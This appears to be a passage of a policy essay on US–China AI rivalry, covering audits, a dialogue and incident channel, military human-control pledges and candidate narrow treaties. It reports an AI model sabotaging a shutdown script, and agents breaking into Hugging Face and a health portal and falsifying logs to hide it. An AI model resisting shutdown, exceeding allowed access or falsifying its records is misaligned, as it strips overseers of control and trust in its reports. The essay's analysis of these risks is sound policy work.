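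Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government pay for large-scale repairs to flaws in open-source software. Like the repairs to Linux, these would protect Chinese users too. They argue that the work would show Beijing that the United States was using its lead for more than military advantage.

Domestic audits are a newer kind of unilateral measure. On 29 September 2026, leading American AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply. Koonin warns that documentation rules can turn into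 "compliance theater", and voluntary commitments with tight deadlines run the same risk.

These audits place no limit on Chinese developers, but they could make a later agreement easier to verify. A company that keeps reliable records of its training runs and safety tests for an auditor already has much of what a foreign inspector would ask to see. The two governments would still have to settle how much of those records the inspector could read.

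Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each government would take such domestic measures to reduce the dangers of AI for its own security, whatever the other did. Officials and experts from the two countries would meet to share warnings about new threats and methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control.

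Some of these methods could help a rival build more capable systems. Sheehan's test is whether a method improves safety much more than capability. The United States should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Officials will not have such figures for real techniques, so they would have to judge case by case. If direct technical exchange seemed too risky, they could discuss general approaches to testing instead.

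Sheehan thinks American officials could also learn from how China regulates AI. Chinese developers must register and test many of their models, and regulators have developed technical standards with help from companies and universities. He rejects the censorship this system serves, but argues that parts of the system would be useful in a democracy.

The meetings would also let each side judge how seriously the other takes a danger. Without them, leaders tend to assume that the other side is ignoring safety. An American delegation could not simply trust a Chinese official's promise to test for a certain risk, but it could learn from detailed questions whether anyone in Beijing had thought the problem through. This is useful evidence, but a government can understand a danger well and still choose to take the risk. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may prove insufficient as the technology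 advances.

### From "unlikely" to "none"

When agreement is unlikely, governments have good reason to prepare for having none, but they should still take the chance of one into account. Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance of an agreement that would be worth 20 units to it. The expected value is 2 units, so spending 1 unit on talks and verification research is sensible if there would be no chance without them. Another policy that cut the chance to 2 per cent would reduce that expected value by 1.6 units. The policy may still be worthwhile, but a government that plans as if the chance were already zero will overlook this loss.

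Securing weights, repairing software and auditing companies are easy to justify because they do little or nothing to make agreement less likely. Denying chips and threatening sabotage need a stronger justification because they can make talks more likely to fail, even though they may protect the United States if that happens.

Governments compete and negotiate at the same time. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule came into force. China's account of the meeting included a promise of closer cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Two of the American officials present ran departments that had helped to draft the rule. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, and analysts told CNA that the truce was fragile, so the episode shows only that new controls need not end talks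 immediately. Brundage and Werner recommend this kind of dual-track policy, and point out that Washington and Moscow sold rival nuclear power technology to developing countries while they negotiated limits on weapons.

Complete separation would make AI development harder to monitor even if talks continued. When a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, the data centre's owner knows how much computing power it uses, and the US government can ask the owner for that information. If the developer moves to Huawei chips in China, as Zhipu and DeepSeek are preparing to do, that information stays in China. A registry of new chips would also become harder to set up, because it would have to cover Chinese factories too.

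American bargaining power may also be temporary. If the controls will lose much of their force within ten years, the United States can get more for easing them now than later. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that China would take the chips and break its promises. Sheehan also opposes such a trade, arguing that a government will not do difficult safety work well if it sees the work as a concession to a foreign power. This argument is convincing for research and testing, where poor effort is easy to hide, but it matters less for concessions that outsiders can measure, such as letting inspectors count the chips in a data centre.

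### Whether plans for rivalry create it

The strongest objection to unilateral planning is that it can cause the failure of cooperation it predicts. Brundage and Werner argue that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they might cut corners on safety, combine their companies into one national champion or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. China could also build a data centre drawing 5 to 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. In April 2025, Brundage and Werner did not think Chinese leaders saw American AI as such a threat yet, so they saw an opportunity to negotiate before that happened.

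The Cairo Review essay makes the stronger claim that American policy has blocked progress towards an international safety regime and will continue to. Events since 2025 only partly support this. The two governments agreed to hold talks and set up an incident hotline while American controls grew stricter. They have not accepted any binding limit, but it is unclear whether a gentler policy would have produced one.

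China's drive for independence in chips also began before the United States imposed its broad controls in 2022. According to Brundage and Werner, by 2025 China had been investing heavily in its own chip supply chain for a decade. The controls probably gave Chinese companies more reason to buy domestic chips, but lifting the controls now would probably not end the effort, because Beijing has learned that Washington can cut off its supply.

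The charge is most convincing where a plan leaves the rival no good alternative to racing. A country that protects its model weights and repairs its software threatens no one. But if it also announces that it will deny its rival every input for as long as possible, the rival gains little from restraint, because the controls will continue anyway. Washington could reduce this problem by stating what China would have to do for a particular control to end. Dodge and Hochberg would refuse, since they want the controls to keep China behind, not to change its behaviour.

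### What a lead is for

Winning a race does not by itself make the winner's systems safe. Dodge and Hochberg cite tests by Palisade Research, a safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. The model still bypassed the script in seven of 100 runs when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, and the model is now old, but Dodge and Hochberg regard such behaviour as a reason to stop advanced AI from spreading. They nevertheless recommend that the United States develop it as quickly as possible.

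Supporters of a lead can reply, as Aschenbrenner did, that the leader can use part of it for safety work. Chip controls and better protection of weights would lengthen the time available, so measures designed for competition could also allow more caution. If the loss of rented chips really did double the time between Moonshot's major releases, American companies could take longer to test their models.

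A lead allows more caution only if someone is willing to give up part of it, and the strategies that value the lead most discourage this. Dodge and Hochberg want maximum speed. Koonin would let examiners require changes to a model, but he calls any regulation that slows Western development without equally slowing others "strategic abdication". By that standard, a government with a six-month lead could never use even one month of it for extra testing. A government that wanted to use its lead for safety would have to decide beforehand how many months it would give up, and which test results would make it do so.

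## Narrow agreements between rivals

Washington and Beijing have agreed on a few limited points while competing over AI. These agreements are the best available test of the strong thesis, which rules out any meaningful agreement. None of them limits the development of AI, so they are not evidence against the weak thesis.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they published further results in almost identical words. The American text, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), provides for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel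 for incidents. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same elements, with the exchange "in November". Neither text defines an incident, sets a date for opening the channel or requires anyone to use it.

The most visible difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Trump dislikes the term "AI", and an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the new one without changing AI's legal definition, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. The Super Intelligence Dialogue therefore covers AI in general, not only systems far more capable than people. The White House said both sides had agreed on the name, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Though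 trivial, the dispute shows that two governments can publish nearly the same text and still differ over what they agreed.

The United States and China differ more seriously over where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two governments can exchange views without settling that question.

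It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages relations with China for the Trump administration, said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Chinese account of the summit, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication about AI's safety risks. The account mentions no session of the dialogue, no exchange of testing methods and no opening of the channel. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued the same day, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises talks on nuclear risks but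 does not mention AI. The main new result on AI was a spoken understanding about military decisions.

### What an incident channel needs

A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their main AI companies report serious incidents. In the United States, such duties come mainly from state laws. California gives developers 15 days to report, and starting in January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November. Those deadlines are too long for a warning about an AI agent active in another country's network, though they may suit a regulator that studies accidents.

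The governments would also need a threshold for giving notice. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This has already happened elsewhere. VOA cites reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A high threshold would mean fewer messages, but the best time for a warning might pass before an incident met it.

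Someone has to judge quickly whether a report meets the threshold. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in the existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders fast, so the staff would need direct access to them.

Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning would explain what the agent is attacking and how to stop it, which could reveal a model's abilities or a flaw it exploits. This is a mild form of the transparency–security trade-off, because the sender chooses what to disclose. Suppose an escaped American agent enters a Chinese power company's network. Without a warning, there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing takes it for a deliberate attack and retaliates, doing 10 units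 of harm to the United States. If a warning cuts that chance to 10 per cent, it reduces the expected harm by 2 units, and Washington should send it as long as disclosing the details would do less harm than that.

The sender's interest can therefore partly replace the inspectors used in other agreements. But the receiver has to believe the message, and a government that attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident. Suppose 80 per cent of such intrusions are accidents and the responsible government always reports them. Beijing would learn nothing from a message if every deliberate attacker made the same excuse, but if only half did, a message would raise the probability of an accident to about 89 per cent. A warning that arrived before the victim had noticed anything, with instructions for shutting the agent down, would be more convincing, because few attackers would give up their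 access.

### A ceiling or a foundation

Chris McGuire thinks September's results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but she told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would start with how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. According to Yeni Safak, Bessent has suggested more ambitious topics, including how to respond to agents that nobody controls and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state actors.

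These experts largely agree about the near future but differ over whether cooperation can expand later. Cooperation on drugs is a hopeful sign. In the same list of September results, Xinhua reports that American and Chinese agencies jointly solved several cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and caught dozens of suspects. Neither country loses power to the other when police arrest a trafficker, and the same would be true of a terrorist looking for help with a pathogen.

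Trump's statements on AI regulation are harder to interpret. After meeting Xi, he said that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In the same week, he told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. The two statements are compatible if he wants each country to write its own rules, which would leave little for a joint agreement to cover.

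### Human control of military decisions

Rivals have most readily agreed that people should keep control of weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, but neither defined control or proposed a way to check it. To verify compliance, each would have to examine the other's nuclear command system, which is among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

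The understanding also required both governments to give up very little, since neither had said it wanted to let a machine decide. CNAS's test is whether an agreement restrains what states do, and there is no sign that this one has. It may still be useful later, because officials who oppose automating part of the nuclear forces can point to their own leader's commitment.

The understanding reached in Shenzhen covers more than nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain. In remarks reported by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The first version would require a person's involvement whenever a drone selects a target, while the second could allow thousands of autonomous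 strikes within an operation a general had ordered. Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Keeping a human involved does not guarantee human judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to act faster than their adversaries. He warns that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. One officer working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds to review each of the 1,000 strikes on the first day of the Iran war. Armed forces share such work among many people, but a commander who wants speed still has a reason to keep each review short.

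### The talks on autonomous weapons

A larger group of states has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so any state can block a result. Their mandate is to draft elements of an agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026, and it leaves open whether the agreement should be binding. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. At the start of that year, negotiators had a draft text that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, but no treaty.

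The effect of a ban depends largely on which weapons it covers. In a 2022 paper for the talks, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as combining several features, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they can learn to exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon. American policy, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. Both countries can therefore endorse human control without giving up anything they plan to build.

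The convention has no inspection system, and inspectors would struggle to enforce a stricter ban anyway, because a drone that waits for approval may be physically identical to one that does not.

### Rules for behaviour

Vaynman and Volpe advise states to manage behaviour instead of capability for technologies in the dead zone, such as cyber weapons. A state may then own any of these technologies but promises not to use them in certain ways. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would signal dangerous manoeuvres and would not simulate attacks on each other. The agreement didn't limit either side's ships, and it didn't need inspectors because each captain could see what the other was doing.

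A closer precedent for AI is the 2015 understanding in which Presidents Obama and Xi said neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets for its own firms. In 2016 the security company FireEye found that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the understanding. By 2018 American officials were saying that China was breaking its promise. The episode is weak evidence against the strong thesis. The understanding may have restrained China for a few years, but Washington had also threatened sanctions shortly before it, and that threat may explain some of the restraint.

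Behaviour rules work best when the victim can see a violation and tell who committed it. A rule against releasing AI agents into other countries' networks might sometimes meet both conditions. A rule that a person must approve every strike does not meet the first, because a destroyed building looks the same whether or not anyone approved the attack. Behaviour rules also cannot deal with a model that escapes its developer's control if the first visible sign is a disaster.

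### Testing Koonin's three candidates

Koonin chose autonomous weapons, biological and chemical design, and attacks on nuclear command for narrow agreements because the possible harms are severe, the beneficial uses are few, and some authoritarian states might also see restraint as in their interest. His model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he calls "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing". Such agreements fit his general argument that countries comply when they have to give up little. But it is harder to show that an agreement changed a country's behavior when it required little of that country.

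**Autonomous weapons** are the weakest candidate. A software update could remove the need for human approval, and even Harack and colleagues, who are hopeful about verification at data centres, doubt that states could verify much about weapons. Investigators could ask for records of who approved a disputed strike, but the accused state itself would have kept them. A ban would also greatly disadvantage any armed force that expects its enemy to jam its drones. It could make an accidental clash less likely, but it would not reduce the dangers of frontier models.

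A rule against **attacks on nuclear command** would be somewhat easier to check, because the victim may find the intruder in its own systems. The victim may not be able to tell whether AI carried out the intrusion, so the rule should cover attacks by any means. It will also struggle to tell spying from preparation for an attack, since the same access can serve both.

Under such a ban, a state that hopes to disable its rival's missiles in a war would lose an option, while one with a smaller arsenal, such as China, would gain more security. The ban could greatly improve safety, because a government that finds intruders in its command system during a crisis may fear losing its weapons and use them first. A promise would probably not stop a state that had already decided to risk nuclear war, but it could discourage peacetime intrusions that might cause a false alarm. The incident channel could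 help to explain any accidental ones.

**Biological and chemical design** is the most promising candidate. Nobody can watch a scientist ask a model for help, so Koonin would rely on DNA screening. He warns that AI is weakening this check because it can help design new sequences that screening databases do not recognise. He also notes that an open letter signed by AI executives calls for stricter rules on DNA sequences but does not mention biosecurity rules for AI companies.

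Each government could also test the other country's released models without sending inspectors, as CAISI already does with Chinese models. American officials can download open-weight Chinese models and test them in private. Chinese officials could test American models through their public services, although the companies might notice and block them. These tests would miss models that a developer kept secret, but a terrorist is much more likely to use one that anybody can obtain.

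An agreement not to release models that fail a biological test would not deprive states of any lawful weapon, since the Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons. Vaccine researchers might lose some help from general-purpose models unless developers gave them separate access. The safety value is high because each country's precautions would protect both countries. Unlike the statements on human control, such an agreement would restrain developers in a way outsiders could observe, so it could meet CNAS's test.

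The two governments would first have to agree on the test and on what counts as failing it, so the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected matters. They would also have to address the rule's heavier burden on China's open-weight developers, who could not rely on safeguards to pass the test. Beijing would probably want something in return.
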